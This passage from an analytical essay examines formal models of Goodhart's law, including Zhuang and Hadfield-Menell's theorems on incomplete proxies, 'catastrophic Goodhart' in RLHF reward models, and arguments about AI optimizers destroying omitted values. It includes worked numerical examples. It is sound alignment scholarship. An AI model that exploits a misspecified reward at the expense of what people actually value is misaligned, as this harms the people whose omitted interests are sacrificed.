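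That answer works well for attributes that are close to indispensable. It is weaker elsewhere, because the condition covers every feasible state with k at its floor, including states unlike anything people have experienced. Suppose the budget in the standing example were 100 instead of 20. The optimizer would then reach x = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63, and the person who began at (3, 3) with a true utility of 6 would end up better off with no beauty at all. Actual Balance would go from true to false, even though the person's values and starting point had not changed. Ideal proxy loss would grow from 2.40 to 4.66, because the best state would improve by more than the proxy optimum. To judge whether Actual Balance holds, then, a person has to know how much an optimizer could achieve as well as what they care about.

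Whether Actual Balance holds also depends on how finely one divides the attributes. Suppose beauty is split into natural beauty y and art z, a state is feasible when 2^x + 2^(y + z) ≤ 20, and U = x + y + z, with all floors at 0 and x as the proxy. From (3, 1.5, 1.5), where U = 6, the optimizer ends at (4.25, 0, 0), with the same loss of 1.75 as before. But Actual Balance now fails, because a world without natural beauty could have more art and be better than the present one, as could a world without art that had more natural beauty.

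A weaker premise fixes this, namely that the present state is better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their floors. Theorem 1 places the proxy optimum among those states, so the proof still works. This premise holds in the divided example, and it is easier to believe because it doesn't require any single omitted attribute to be irreplaceable.

### "Catastrophic Goodhart" as a return to the baseline

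*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) models a proxy as true utility plus a random error, and optimization as selecting options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. The proxy omits no attribute. The loss comes from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, an extremely high score almost always results from an extreme error. As the threshold rises without limit, expected true utility returns to its average over all options, the same as for a random choice. This return to the average is the established technical meaning of "catastrophic Goodhart", although the phrase suggests a very large loss.

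In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's ratings, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while their true utility is no higher than the original model's. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the result describes a possible failure more than an observed one.

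If the baseline counts as the starting state, optimizing the proxy loses no utility in this limit. The shortfall from the best option can still be large, or unlimited if true utility has no upper bound. Thomas and Kwa leave it as an exercise to prove that selection does no worse in expectation than choosing at random when error and utility are independent, though it can do worse when they are dependent.

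Other papers on the same kind of model use the vocabulary differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use "catastrophic" for a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit, which they obtain by letting the error depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect strong when the expected goal falls to its minimum and weak when it stays below some level that is itself below the maximum. They have no separate category for ending below the starting point, so a proxy that does moderate harm counts as weak, and so does one that does a great deal of good but less than the most possible.

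## Monotonicity: when more is always better and always costs something

The model assumes that the proxy, the cost function and true utility are all strictly increasing. Together, the first two assumptions imply that an attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The third matters only for judging the end state.

If cost rises with every attribute and the proxy always rises with the attributes it mentions, lowering an unmentioned attribute frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy. At any proxy optimum, every unmentioned attribute must therefore be at its minimum. If either assumption fails, an unmentioned attribute can end up above its minimum.

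### True utility: nuisances and ideal levels

In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the attributes are by definition the things that true utility depends on, so none is irrelevant. A real optimizer also affects many things that nobody cares about. If y in the standing example is one of them, then U = x and minimising y does no harm. If y is a nuisance, such as noise or the pointless meetings of an earlier section, the person wants y at its minimum.

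An early version of the model, in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), treats higher values as more desirable "without loss of generality". This is reasonable for true utility alone, because a nuisance such as noise can be measured as quiet instead. But relabelling also changes the cost function. If noise uses up the budget, more quiet frees some of it, so cost falls as the attribute rises and the exception to monotonicity moves from U to C. The later text of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keeps the convention but drops the claim of generality.

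Many attributes are neither goods nor nuisances, because people want a certain amount of them. Room temperature is one, and the salt in a soup is another. Suppose the ideal level of y is 3 and

U = x − w(y − 3)²,

where the weight w measures how much a departure from the ideal matters. The optimizer still maximizes x subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so it still ends at (4.25, 0). Starting from (3, 3), where U = 3, the person gains about 1.25 from x and loses 9w from y. True utility therefore falls only if w exceeds 1.25/9, or about 0.14.

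| w | U at (3, 3) | U at the proxy optimum | best feasible U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.80 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.25 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 3 | −4.75 | 3.67 |

In the first row, the person would like y to be 3 but cares so little about it that the best feasible state still has y at 0, as is true for any w up to about 0.009. In the second row, the proxy optimum is worse than the best state but better than the starting state. In the last two rows, it is worse than both.

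The change in true utility depends on how far y is from its ideal level as well as on the weight w. If the ideal were 1 and the world started at (3, 1), the fall in y would reduce true utility by only w instead of 9w, and true utility would fall overall only if w exceeded about 1.25. If the ideal were 1 and the world started at (3, 3), the person would have too much y at the start. True utility would then rise from 3 − 4w to 4.25 − w for every positive w, even though the optimizer lowers y past the ideal.

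So a person can suffer a proxy loss without wanting more of everything. Neth's condition for actual loss, Actual Balance, does not require monotone utility, and in the example with the ideal at 3 and the start at (3, 3) it holds exactly when w is above the threshold. Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unlimited losses, the half of the proof that establishes the losses does not need U to rise with each attribute. It uses the fact that cost and proxy are increasing, together with a separate condition on U and C. Assuming that U rises with every attribute mainly guarantees that each cut to an unmentioned attribute, taken by itself, is a loss that something else has to make up.

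### Cost: attributes that are free, or that help

If U = x + y again but y now costs nothing, a state is feasible when 2^x ≤ 20 and both attributes are at least 0. The optimizer raises x to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32. Lowering y would free no budget, so the exchange proof fails at that step. The states (4.32, 0), (4.32, 3) and (4.32, 1000) are all proxy optima, with true utilities of 4.32, 7.32 and 1004.32. Because the model treats the optimizer as a black box, it doesn't determine which optimum is chosen, so y may still end up at its floor of 0 but is no longer guaranteed to.

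When they discuss remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduce a further assumption, an "efficient" robot that does not destroy resources for no gain. A state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while staying at least as close to the starting value in every attribute, and closer in at least one. This settles where y ends up when changing it would not improve the proxy. Starting from (3, 3), an efficient optimizer ends at (4.32, 3). But efficiency does not protect y when lowering it allows a higher x. In the standing example, even an efficient optimizer ends at (4.25, 0), since no other feasible state has x as high.

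An attribute can also help to produce what the proxy rewards. Let x be a firm's output and y its workers' rest, and suppose a state is feasible when

x + (y − 2)² ≤ 5.

Tired workers produce little, so up to y = 2 more rest allows more output. Beyond 2, rest eats into working time.

| y | highest feasible x | U = x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |
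| 3 | 4 | 7 |

An optimizer that maximizes output x stops at (5, 2), because reducing rest y below 2 would lower output. This is true whether the floor of y is 0 or −1000. From a start at (3, 3), the workers keep most of their rest even though the proxy leaves it out, and true utility rises from 6 to 7, 0.25 short of the best feasible state.

But they keep rest only because it is useful, and only in the amount that maximizes output. Suppose a unit of rest matters ten times as much as a unit of output, so that U = x + 10y. The start at (3, 3) is then worth 33, and the proxy optimum at (5, 2) is worth 25. The person is clearly worse off, yet no attribute is near an extreme if the floor of y is −1000. Unlike the earlier cases in which an attribute reached its floor without harm, this one requires a cost function that does not always rise.

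### The proxy: quotas and ceilings

A proxy can stop rising too. A sales quota is an everyday example, if the manager doesn't care by how much the staff exceed it. In the standing example, let the proxy be x up to some cap and constant beyond it. Once x has reached the cap, the last step of the exchange proof fails, because spending freed budget on x no longer raises the proxy. Every feasible state with x at or above the cap is a proxy optimum:

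| cap on the proxy | lowest U at a proxy optimum | highest U at a proxy optimum | U for an efficient optimizer from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 6.64 | 6.00 |
| 3.5 | 3.50 | 6.62 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

A low cap allows good outcomes but doesn't guarantee them. With a cap of 3, the world at (3, 3) is already at a proxy optimum, so an efficient optimizer leaves it unchanged. A wasteful one could end at (3, 0), which is worse than anything the uncapped proxy produces. The cap removes the pressure to reduce y, but the final value of y depends on which proxy optimum the optimizer reaches.

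The proxy has to stop rising for its optimum to change; slowing down isn't enough. For example, the proxy −2^(−x) gains less from each additional unit of x and never reaches 0, but it is still strictly increasing, so its optimum is (4.25, 0), the same as for x itself.

### Correlated attributes and limited control

I think the strongest objection to the cost assumption is about what an optimizer can do. In *Proxy misspecification and the capabilities vs. value learning race*, a May 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Sam Marks accepts the minimisation result as a theorem but disputes the premise that the optimizer can vary the attributes freely, subject only to a limit on resources. He does this to resist the conclusion that future AI systems will destroy whatever their objectives leave out.

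Marks's reason is that many of the things people value are highly correlated over the states of the world that are easy to reach, so it is hard to raise one without raising another. With three such things, it is harder still to raise two and not the third, and the difficulty grows with the number of attributes that have to move together. Marks adds in a footnote, crediting the idea to Ben Edelman, that agents choose actions rather than states. Actions come from a space with far fewer dimensions, and each one affects many attributes at once.

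"Hard" here means that separating the attributes takes capability. The standing example can make this exact. Keep the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and suppose the optimizer can't push x more than some gap g above y. In the model's terms, this breaks the assumption about cost, because lowering y can now turn a feasible state into an infeasible one. The optimizer still maximizes x alone:

| widest gap g | end state (x, y) | U = x + y |
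|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 1 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 2 | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 |
| 3 | (4.15, 1.15) | 5.30 |
| 4.25 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

An optimizer that can't separate the two attributes at all brings about the best feasible state even though it ignores one of them. Someone who starts at (3, 3) benefits as long as the gap stays below 2. Beyond that, a more capable optimizer makes them worse off.

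Marks reaches the same conclusion and treats it as a concession. He says that each level of capability has a margin of error within which a proxy is close enough to true utility, and that this margin shrinks as capability grows. In the example, let the proxy be x + vy, where v is between 0 and 1. If the gap can't exceed 2, the person at (3, 3) comes to no harm even when v is 0. Once the optimizer can make the gap any size, v has to be at least 1/4 to avoid harm, because a proxy with v = 1/4 ends at (4, 2) and one with a smaller v goes further. The margin narrows in a single step here. Marks's claim that it shrinks steadily in general is plausible, but he doesn't derive it, and he says he has no particular measure of "error" in mind.

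The same thing can happen to an attribute that survives because it is useful. Suppose new machinery changes the firm's limit from x + (y − 2)² ≤ 5 to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 40, with floors at 0. Every state that was feasible before is still feasible, so the firm's maximum output cannot fall. But output no longer requires rest. The optimizer moves from (5, 2) to (5.29, 0), gaining 0.29 units of output and eliminating the workers' rest. With U = x + y, true utility drops from 7 to 5.29.

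Marks hopes that AI systems' methods for learning what people value will improve along with everything else. He pictures a race between increasingly accurate proxies and a narrowing margin, and he doesn't say which will win because that depends on empirical facts about which he has no strong views. He also sets aside every other way an AI system might go wrong.

How much this objection weakens the theorem depends on the time scale, because Theorem 1 concerns only the end point. If the feasible set includes states in which the correlation between attributes breaks down, an optimizer that can reach every feasible state will find them, however strongly the attributes were correlated at the start. Marks's argument applies to the long period before that. Neth considers a related possibility, that outside events keep the optimizer from minimising the attributes it ignores. He grants that this lack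 of control might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on it always doing so.

### Does the model assume its own conclusion?

A commenter on Marks's post makes a more basic complaint about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. The commenter suspects that they set out to prove Goodhart's law is a problem and picked a setting where it would be one, when they should have picked the setting first and then checked whether the problem arose. If utility and cost both strictly increase in every attribute, there will always be trade-offs, and therefore problems. The commenter thinks this assumption is false more often than not. They still find it informative to ask what happens if trade-offs are unavoidable, but would call the result a good metaphor rather than a model with predictive power.

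The first part of the complaint is mostly right. *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, the early text, openly states that the attribute space "enforces tradeoffs". Strictly increasing cost makes trade-offs unavoidable once the budget runs out, and the paper gives no independent evidence that the world works this way.

The second part is too strong, because the two bank accounts from an earlier section satisfy all three assumptions, yet emptying one into the other leaves the owner no worse off.

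In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) turn a worry of this sort into a general requirement. They ask what a formal model would need in order to inform the debate over whether almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but they take no position in that debate. One requirement is that people designed or chose the model mainly because it is a reasonably accurate picture of what they want to study, though an honest attempt at some accuracy is enough. Chess meets this requirement as a model of the game people play, but not as a model of war between two medieval kingdoms.

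The attribute model has a harder time meeting another of their conditions, which is that the things people care about must not be basic ingredients of the environment. As an extreme violation, they mention a model in which the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm". The attribute model is less crude, but its coordinates are the things people value, and the optimizer adjusts them directly. Marks objects to this same feature when he points out that agents choose actions.

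The easiest defense of the theorem is that it is conditional. Kovarik and colleagues themselves allow that an inaccurate model can be informative about a particular argument if it captures the mechanism the argument depends on. In their example, a crude model can help settle whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, but only if the Moon moves in the model. The argument that an optimizer will sacrifice whatever its objective omits depends on trade-offs, so a model of it has to include them. Simple models are also useful because, as Kovarik and colleagues note, rigorous results require an environment in which experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal, which they can't do in the real world.

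The defender can also weaken the assumption that cost rises with every attribute everywhere. The exchange proof requires only that if an unmentioned attribute is above its floor at a supposed proxy optimum, some cut to it would allow a higher proxy value. Many improvements can therefore be made without raising cost, as long as they run out before the optimum is reached. Rest can also be useful to a firm for now, provided the firm could eventually do without it.

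That weaker assumption is an empirical claim, and the best argument for it concerns very powerful optimizers. Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument with the premise that almost anything in the environment can be used as a source of material or energy. If so, an optimizer that leaves something intact gives up whatever else it could have done with the parts. Strictly increasing cost is then a reasonable approximation for an optimizer that can take nearly anything apart. A university dean who maximizes publications cannot do that, and it is unclear whether neglecting a given attribute would free any resources for the dean to use.

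## Boundedness: how far attributes and utility can fall

If true utility is strictly increasing, lowering any attribute reduces it, but the loss can be of any size. When y falls from −10 to −100, utility drops by 90 units if it contains the term y, but by less than a thousandth of a unit if it contains 2^y instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition to their main theorem on how far the world can move in any direction while staying both feasible and good.

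### Theorem 2

The compactness condition holds when, for every utility level u, the set of states s with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, that is, closed and bounded. These are the states that the cost limit allows and that have utility of at least u. The condition does not involve the floors. Because C and U are continuous, the set is always closed, so the condition can fail only if the set is unbounded for some u.

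The standing example satisfies the condition. The cost limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 keeps each attribute below log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32, so if x + y is at least u, neither attribute can be below u − 4.32. The example of the two bank accounts, with x + y ≤ 0 and U = x + y, does not satisfy it. The state (1000000, −1000000) has utility 0, and so does the state produced by any larger transfer, so the set of states with utility at least 0 is unbounded.

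According to Theorem 2, the compactness condition holds if and only if

- for every level u,
- for every continuous subset proxy that strictly increases with the attributes it depends on,
- and for every attribute k that this proxy omits,
- there is a number B such that, if the floor of k is below B, optimizing the proxy takes true utility to u or lower.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call such optimization "u-costly". If the proxy tends to its highest feasible value, true utility must settle at or below u. If the proxy only approaches that value repeatedly, true utility must repeatedly return to levels near u or lower.

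Neth restates the theorem as applying to "some unmentioned feature", whereas the original applies to every omitted attribute. The proof supports the original version, so a low enough floor on any one omitted attribute is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion.

### The forward proof

Suppose the compactness condition holds. Fix a level u, a proxy, an omitted attribute k, and the floors of all the other attributes.

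1. Call a state acceptable if it satisfies the cost limit, respects those other floors and is worth at least u. If there are no acceptable states, optimization has to end below u, and the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set. A continuous function always has a highest value on a compact set, so there is an acceptable state a at which the proxy is as high as it can be among acceptable states.
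3. Starting from a, lower k a little and use the freed budget to raise some attribute that the proxy depends on. This is the exchange from Theorem 1, and it takes the proxy above its value at a.
4. The new state is feasible as long as the floor of k is low enough to allow the cut. This is where B comes from.
5. The highest feasible value of the proxy is therefore above anything an acceptable state offers. Once the optimizer gets close enough to that value, it is in a state worth less than u.

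The bank accounts illustrate the other direction of the theorem. They fail the compactness condition. The owner's total ends at 0 however low the second account's floor is, so no B works for u = −1.

Theorem 1 gives a shorter route that also makes B easier to interpret. Under the compactness condition, attribute k has a lowest value among the affordable states worth at least u. Take that value as B. If the floor of k is lower still, an optimizer that drives k to its floor ends in a state that can't be worth u. The same B works for every proxy that omits k. (A proxy optimum is certain to exist here, because every feasible state is worth at least as much as the state with all attributes at their floors, so the feasible states form a closed part of one of the compact sets.)

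In the standing example, with x as the proxy, B can be calculated for any level:

| level u | the floor of y has to be below |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.00 |
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |
| −10 | −14.32 |
| −100 | −104.32 |

### The floor comes after the level

In the theorem, u comes before B, so B can depend on u, as it does in the table. Reversing the order gives a different claim, that a single floor is low enough for optimization to end at or below every u. The difference is the same as that between "for every number there is a larger one" and "there is a number larger than all the others".

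The reversed claim is false in every world the model covers. True utility rises with each attribute, and no attribute can be below its floor, so no feasible state is worse than the one with all attributes at their floors. For example, if U = x + y, utility can't fall below 0 when both floors are 0, or below −100 when the floor of x is 0 and the floor of y is −100.

The theorem is about a family of worlds that differ in the floor of one attribute. For any given loss, optimization causes at least that much in the worlds where the floor is low enough. Someone in one of these worlds still has to find out how low its floor is. The paper's wording can easily be read as a different claim, that utility falls without limit in a single world as optimization continues. In the abstract, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimizing an incomplete proxy indefinitely "leads to arbitrarily low overall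 utility", and after the proof they call the resulting states "unboundedly undesirable in the limit".

The model assigns every attribute a floor, so the wording is not literally correct. It would be if y had no floor, because the proxy x could then approach 4.32 without ever reaching it. As x did so, 2^y would approach 0, so y would fall without limit and true utility would fall with it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell seem to have noticed late how important the floors are. In the June 2020 supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, they call compactness "the key criterion" in the theorem. In the published paper they list two criteria, and the second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor. The theorem is the same in both texts.

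A NeurIPS referee of the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarized the theorem roughly as follows: if some region of the space is unboundedly bad, optimization will do unlimited damage. This summary shows why the floors matter, since fixing them rules out any such region, but it omits compactness. If neither bank account had a floor, some states would be arbitrarily poor, such as one with both accounts deep in debt, but an optimizer that moves money from one account to the other would never reach that state.

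Cross and colleagues describe the result as giving conditions under which omitting one attribute "always results in catastrophe". Their strict definition of catastrophe requires true value to end at the lowest level of any state. This never happens in the model if the budget allows any attribute to be above its floor, because the worst feasible state has every attribute at its floor, while a proxy optimum has at least one proxy attribute above its floor. Theorem 2 better fits their weaker notion of a partial catastrophe, in which value ends at or below a chosen threshold, provided that the floor is low enough for value to reach that threshold.

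### Three floors and two scales

Lowering the floor of y in the standing example, while keeping that of x at 0, gives these results:

| floor of y | end state | U at the end state | U at the worst feasible state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 0 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | −10 |
| −100 | (4.32, −100) | −95.68 | −100 |

The best feasible state is (3.32, 3.32) in every row, with U = 6.64. When the floor drops from −10 to −100, the optimizer lowers y by another 90 units to gain about 0.00007 units of x, because the proxy does not penalize lowering y.

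Now suppose that true utility is the logistic function of x + y, which is the sigmoid from the first section. It ranks all states exactly as x + y does, so the best state and the three end states are unchanged. But it stays between 0 and 1:

| state | x + y | logistic of x + y |
|---|---|---|
| best feasible state | 6.64 | 0.9987 |
| end state, floor of y at 0 | 4.25 | 0.986 |
| end state, floor of y at −10 | −5.68 | 0.003 |
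| end state, floor of y at −100 | −95.68 | about 0 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the sizes of the losses differ greatly. As the floor drops from 0 to −10 to −100, the loss from the best state grows from 2.40 to 12.32 to 102.32 on the first scale, and from 0.013 to 0.995 to 0.999 on the second. So lowering the floor from −10 to −100 makes the loss more than eight times as large for one person but barely changes it for the other.

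Comparing the sizes of losses requires a cardinal scale, on which differences in utility are meaningful. Decision theorists usually derive such a scale from choices between gambles. Suppose the floor of y is −100, so that all the states in the last table are feasible. Someone can choose (4.32, −10) for certain or a gamble that leads to the best state if it succeeds and to (4.32, −100) if it fails. A person who maximizes the expected value of x + y should take the gamble only if the chance of success is above 88 per cent. A person who maximizes the expected value of the logistic function should take it at any chance above about a third of 1 per cent, because for them (4.32, −10) is already nearly as bad as any state can be.

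Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains no gambles, so it can't be used to determine which of these people has the right scale, but Theorem 2 depends on the answer. The compactness condition holds when utility is x + y and fails when utility is the logistic function of x + y, even though the attributes, budget, proxy and end state are the same. Neth proves that every positive affine transformation of utility preserves the condition, and uses the sigmoid to show that some transformations that preserve the ranking do not. So someone who thinks that states of the world can only be ranked can't say whether the condition holds.

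### Too weak and too strong

Neth makes two objections to the compactness condition as an account of when proxies do harm.

One problem is that the condition is too weak. The running example satisfies it, yet the person who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off. "The lower bound rescues us," Neth writes, because the optimizer would have kept cutting y if it could. The condition ignores lower bounds, so it would also hold if y could fall to −100.

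This is consistent with Theorem 2, which also requires a low floor, but it means that compactness alone gives no reason to expect harm. The table of levels shows that harm also depends on the starting point and the floor of y. Someone who starts at (2, 2) loses out only if the floor of y is below −0.26, whereas someone who starts at (3, 3), where U = 6, loses out if it is below 2. Neth's Balance conditions include the floors from the beginning.

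The other objection is that the condition is too strong, because no utility function that is bounded below can satisfy it. Suppose U(s) ≥ m for every state s. Then the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ m is the same as the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0. C falls whenever an attribute falls, so starting from any state in this set, an attribute can fall without limit and the state will stay in the set. The set is therefore unbounded, and the condition fails at u = m.

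Neth finds this implausible as a requirement on values, since proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true utility is the logistic function of x + y, the compactness condition fails, but the optimizer still gives up as much beauty as it can and ends in a suboptimal state.

The compactness condition rules out a lower bound on utility but allows an upper one. For example, true utility U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y) stays below 0 however high the attributes go, but falls without limit as either attribute falls. With the budget of the standing example, this function satisfies the condition.

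The second objection is stronger still because the model defines U for all states, including infeasible ones, and compactness depends on how U behaves at attribute values below the floors. Take the standing example with both floors at 0, and change true utility only for negative values, so that an attribute at a negative value v contributes 2^v − 1 instead of v. The new function is continuous, strictly increasing and never below −2, so the compactness condition fails. But no feasible state has a negative attribute, so every feasible state keeps its utility, the optimizer does the same thing, and the person gains or loses the same amount. Whether the condition holds in this example therefore depends entirely on the utility of infeasible states.

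Those states matter only if the floors could be lower. Under the new function, final utility is about 3.32 whether the floor of y is lowered to −10 or to −100. This is half of the best attainable utility, 6.64, which is a considerable loss, but the loss doesn't keep growing as the floor drops.

### Unbounded utility under uncertainty

Neth adds that there are independent reasons to reject unbounded utility functions, because they cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, and cites Russell and Isaacs (2020). *Infinite Prospects* describes Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last and judges gambles by their average payoff. She considers the St. Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays her 2 dollars if that took one flip, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds 1 dollar to the average (a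 half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so a version that stops after n flips is worth n dollars to her. The full gamble is therefore worth more to her than any finite amount, even though it is certain to pay a finite amount.

This leads Lin to waste money. She holds a ticket for one such gamble, and a stranger offers her 100 dollars plus a ticket for another, played with a different coin, in exchange for it. The trip to meet the stranger costs 50 dollars, so it looks worthwhile. On arrival, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid out 16 dollars. Her own ticket, still unresolved, is worth more to her than 116 dollars, so she refuses the exchange. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so the trip was certain to leave her with her original ticket and 50 dollars less than if she had stayed at home.

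Lin's problem comes from unlimited gains, whereas the compactness condition requires utility to be unlimited in the direction of losses. The same problem can arise with losses when someone doesn't know how low y can go. Suppose they think there is a 1/2 chance that its floor is −2, a 1/4 chance that it is −4, a 1/8 chance that it is −8, and so on. Each possibility lowers the expected value of y at the end of optimization by 1, and there are infinitely many of them, while x never adds more than 4.32. On the scale x + y, maximizing the proxy is therefore worse in expectation than any definite loss, although the actual loss is certain to be finite. On the logistic scale, the expected utility of maximizing the proxy is between 0 and 1.

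How much this counts against unbounded utility is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs blame preferences like Lin's, under which no outcome could have the same value as the St. Petersburg gamble, rather than infinite utilities as such.

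Another response is to keep unbounded utility and restrict the gambles. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) extends the classical results on expected utility so that they no longer require bounded utility and cover any probability distribution with a finite first moment, roughly a finite average. This includes the normal distribution but not the St. Petersburg gamble. A similar restriction on beliefs about the floors would exclude those that make very low floors too likely.

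Theorem 2 still holds mathematically, because its model involves no uncertainty. But the difficulty matters to anyone who wants to use the theorem to guide action, because they need one utility function that both satisfies the compactness condition and gives sensible advice about risks.

### When the loss has a limit

A bound on part of true utility can also be good news. Suppose true utility is the proxy plus a separate term for the unmentioned attributes,

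U(s) = P(s) + h(s),

where P depends only on the attributes in the proxy and h only on the others. Let R be the range of h, meaning the difference between its highest and lowest values over the feasible states. The ideal proxy loss is then at most R.

To prove this, let s* be the proxy optimum and s′ the best feasible state. The loss is

U(s′) − U(s*) = [P(s′) − P(s*)] + [h(s′) − h(s*)].

The first bracket is at most 0, because no feasible state has a higher P than s*. The second is at most R, by the definition of R. The actual loss is also at most R, since the starting state is no better than the best one.

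In the standing example, with both floors at 0, P is x and h is y, which runs from 0 to 4.25. The bound is therefore 4.25, and the ideal loss is 2.40. If the floor of y were −100, R would be 104.25, and the bound would allow a much larger loss. If y contributed 2^y to true utility instead of y, lowering its floor from 0 to −100 would raise R by only about 1.

The proof works for any proxy, with R as the range of the difference between U and P over the feasible states, because it doesn't use the fact that h depends only on unmentioned attributes. So if P is within ε of U at every feasible state, R is at most 2ε, and the person loses at most 2ε of utility when the proxy is maximized, however powerful the optimizer is.

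It is hard to guarantee that a proxy stays close to true utility in every state. A small change to a proxy in a small region can make its largest error much bigger, so testing the proxy on many states isn't enough. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work of Cross and colleagues, presents this guarantee as a possible way to exclude the worst proxies, but raises doubts about whether anyone could implement it.

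The bound is also reassuring only to the extent that R is small compared with what is at stake. For the person from earlier sections with U = x + 20y, R is about 85, which is also the full difference in utility between the worst and best feasible states, and they lose 80.7. Cross and colleagues measure value in one of their models on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best. No loss on that scale can exceed 1, but a loss of 1 takes a person from the best imaginable outcome to the worst.

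### The recommender example again

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content ranking example, true utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The example shows how much the outcome depends on the attributes' floors and the form of the cost function. They write in a caption that optimizing any pair of attributes eventually produces a loss "because this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2", a claim readers can check by hand.

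With all floors at 0, and the sum of revenue and engagement as the proxy, true utility ends at 14.14 of a possible 20, as calculated earlier. By symmetry, it ends at 14.14 for any other pair too. Whether that is a loss depends on the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that begins with high diversity and well-being, and two starting points fit this description:

| start (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | U at the start | U at the end | change |
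|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6.5, 6.5) | 17 | 14.14 | −2.86 |
| (1, 1, 6, 6) | 14 | 14.14 | +0.14 |

Both starting points leave part of the budget unused. If an optimizer starts from the second, uses the rest of the budget, and then cuts diversity and well-being together, true utility rises from 14 to 20, the highest feasible value, and then falls to 14.14. The users and the company end up slightly better off than they began.

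With floors at 0, then, the example doesn't guarantee a loss from every start. Theorem 2 doesn't either, because it guarantees harm only for floors that are low enough. Allowing negative values doesn't help, because the theorem requires cost to rise with each attribute everywhere, and this cost function does so only from 0 upward. With negative values allowed, the feasible states lie within a ball of radius 10, where the sum of the four attributes is never below −20. The compactness condition still holds at every level u, but the theorem's conclusion fails because no floor can bring utility down to −21.

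One could repair the example by changing how negative values count towards the limit of 100, so that lowering an attribute always frees some budget. There are many ways to do this. One is to subtract the square of a negative attribute where the original adds it. Another is to subtract only its size, so that an attribute at −10 frees 10 units and not 100. Both agree with the original for attributes at or above 0. The next table gives true utility at the proxy optimum as the floors of diversity and well-being fall together:

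| floor of both omitted attributes | original cost | square subtracted | size subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| −5 | 14.14 | 7.32 | 4.83 |
| −10 | 14.14 | 4.49 | −4.51 |
| −100 | 14.14 | 0.50 | −175.51 |

Under the original cost, the optimizer leaves both omitted attributes at 0, so lowering the floors changes nothing. If negative attributes free budget according to their squares, true utility falls towards 0 but never below it, because each cut to diversity and well-being frees enough budget for revenue and engagement to grow almost as fast as those two shrink. The compactness condition fails in that case but holds in the last column, where the cuts free much less budget and true utility falls without limit as the floors do.

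## Concavity and substitution: whether gains elsewhere make up for the loss

In the repaired recommender example, true utility either levelled off or fell without limit, depending on how much budget each cut to diversity and well-being freed. An optimizer lowers true utility with each unit of budget it takes from an omitted attribute and raises it with each unit it spends on an attribute in the proxy. How badly the person ends up depends on how these losses and gains compare over the whole exchange.

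### Sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a measure for this comparison. The sensitivity of attribute i is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the extra utility from a little more of the attribute, per unit of budget that the extra amount uses up. Moving a small amount of budget from y to x changes true utility by that amount times the sensitivity of x minus the sensitivity of y.

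In the running example, where U = x + y and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, each attribute has a marginal utility of 1. Raising x increases the left side of the constraint at a rate of 2^x ln 2, so the sensitivity of x is 1 divided by that rate, or about 1.44/2^x. The same formula holds for y, with y in place of x.

| state | U | sensitivity of x | sensitivity of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 6.00 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
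| (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (4, 2) | 6.00 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
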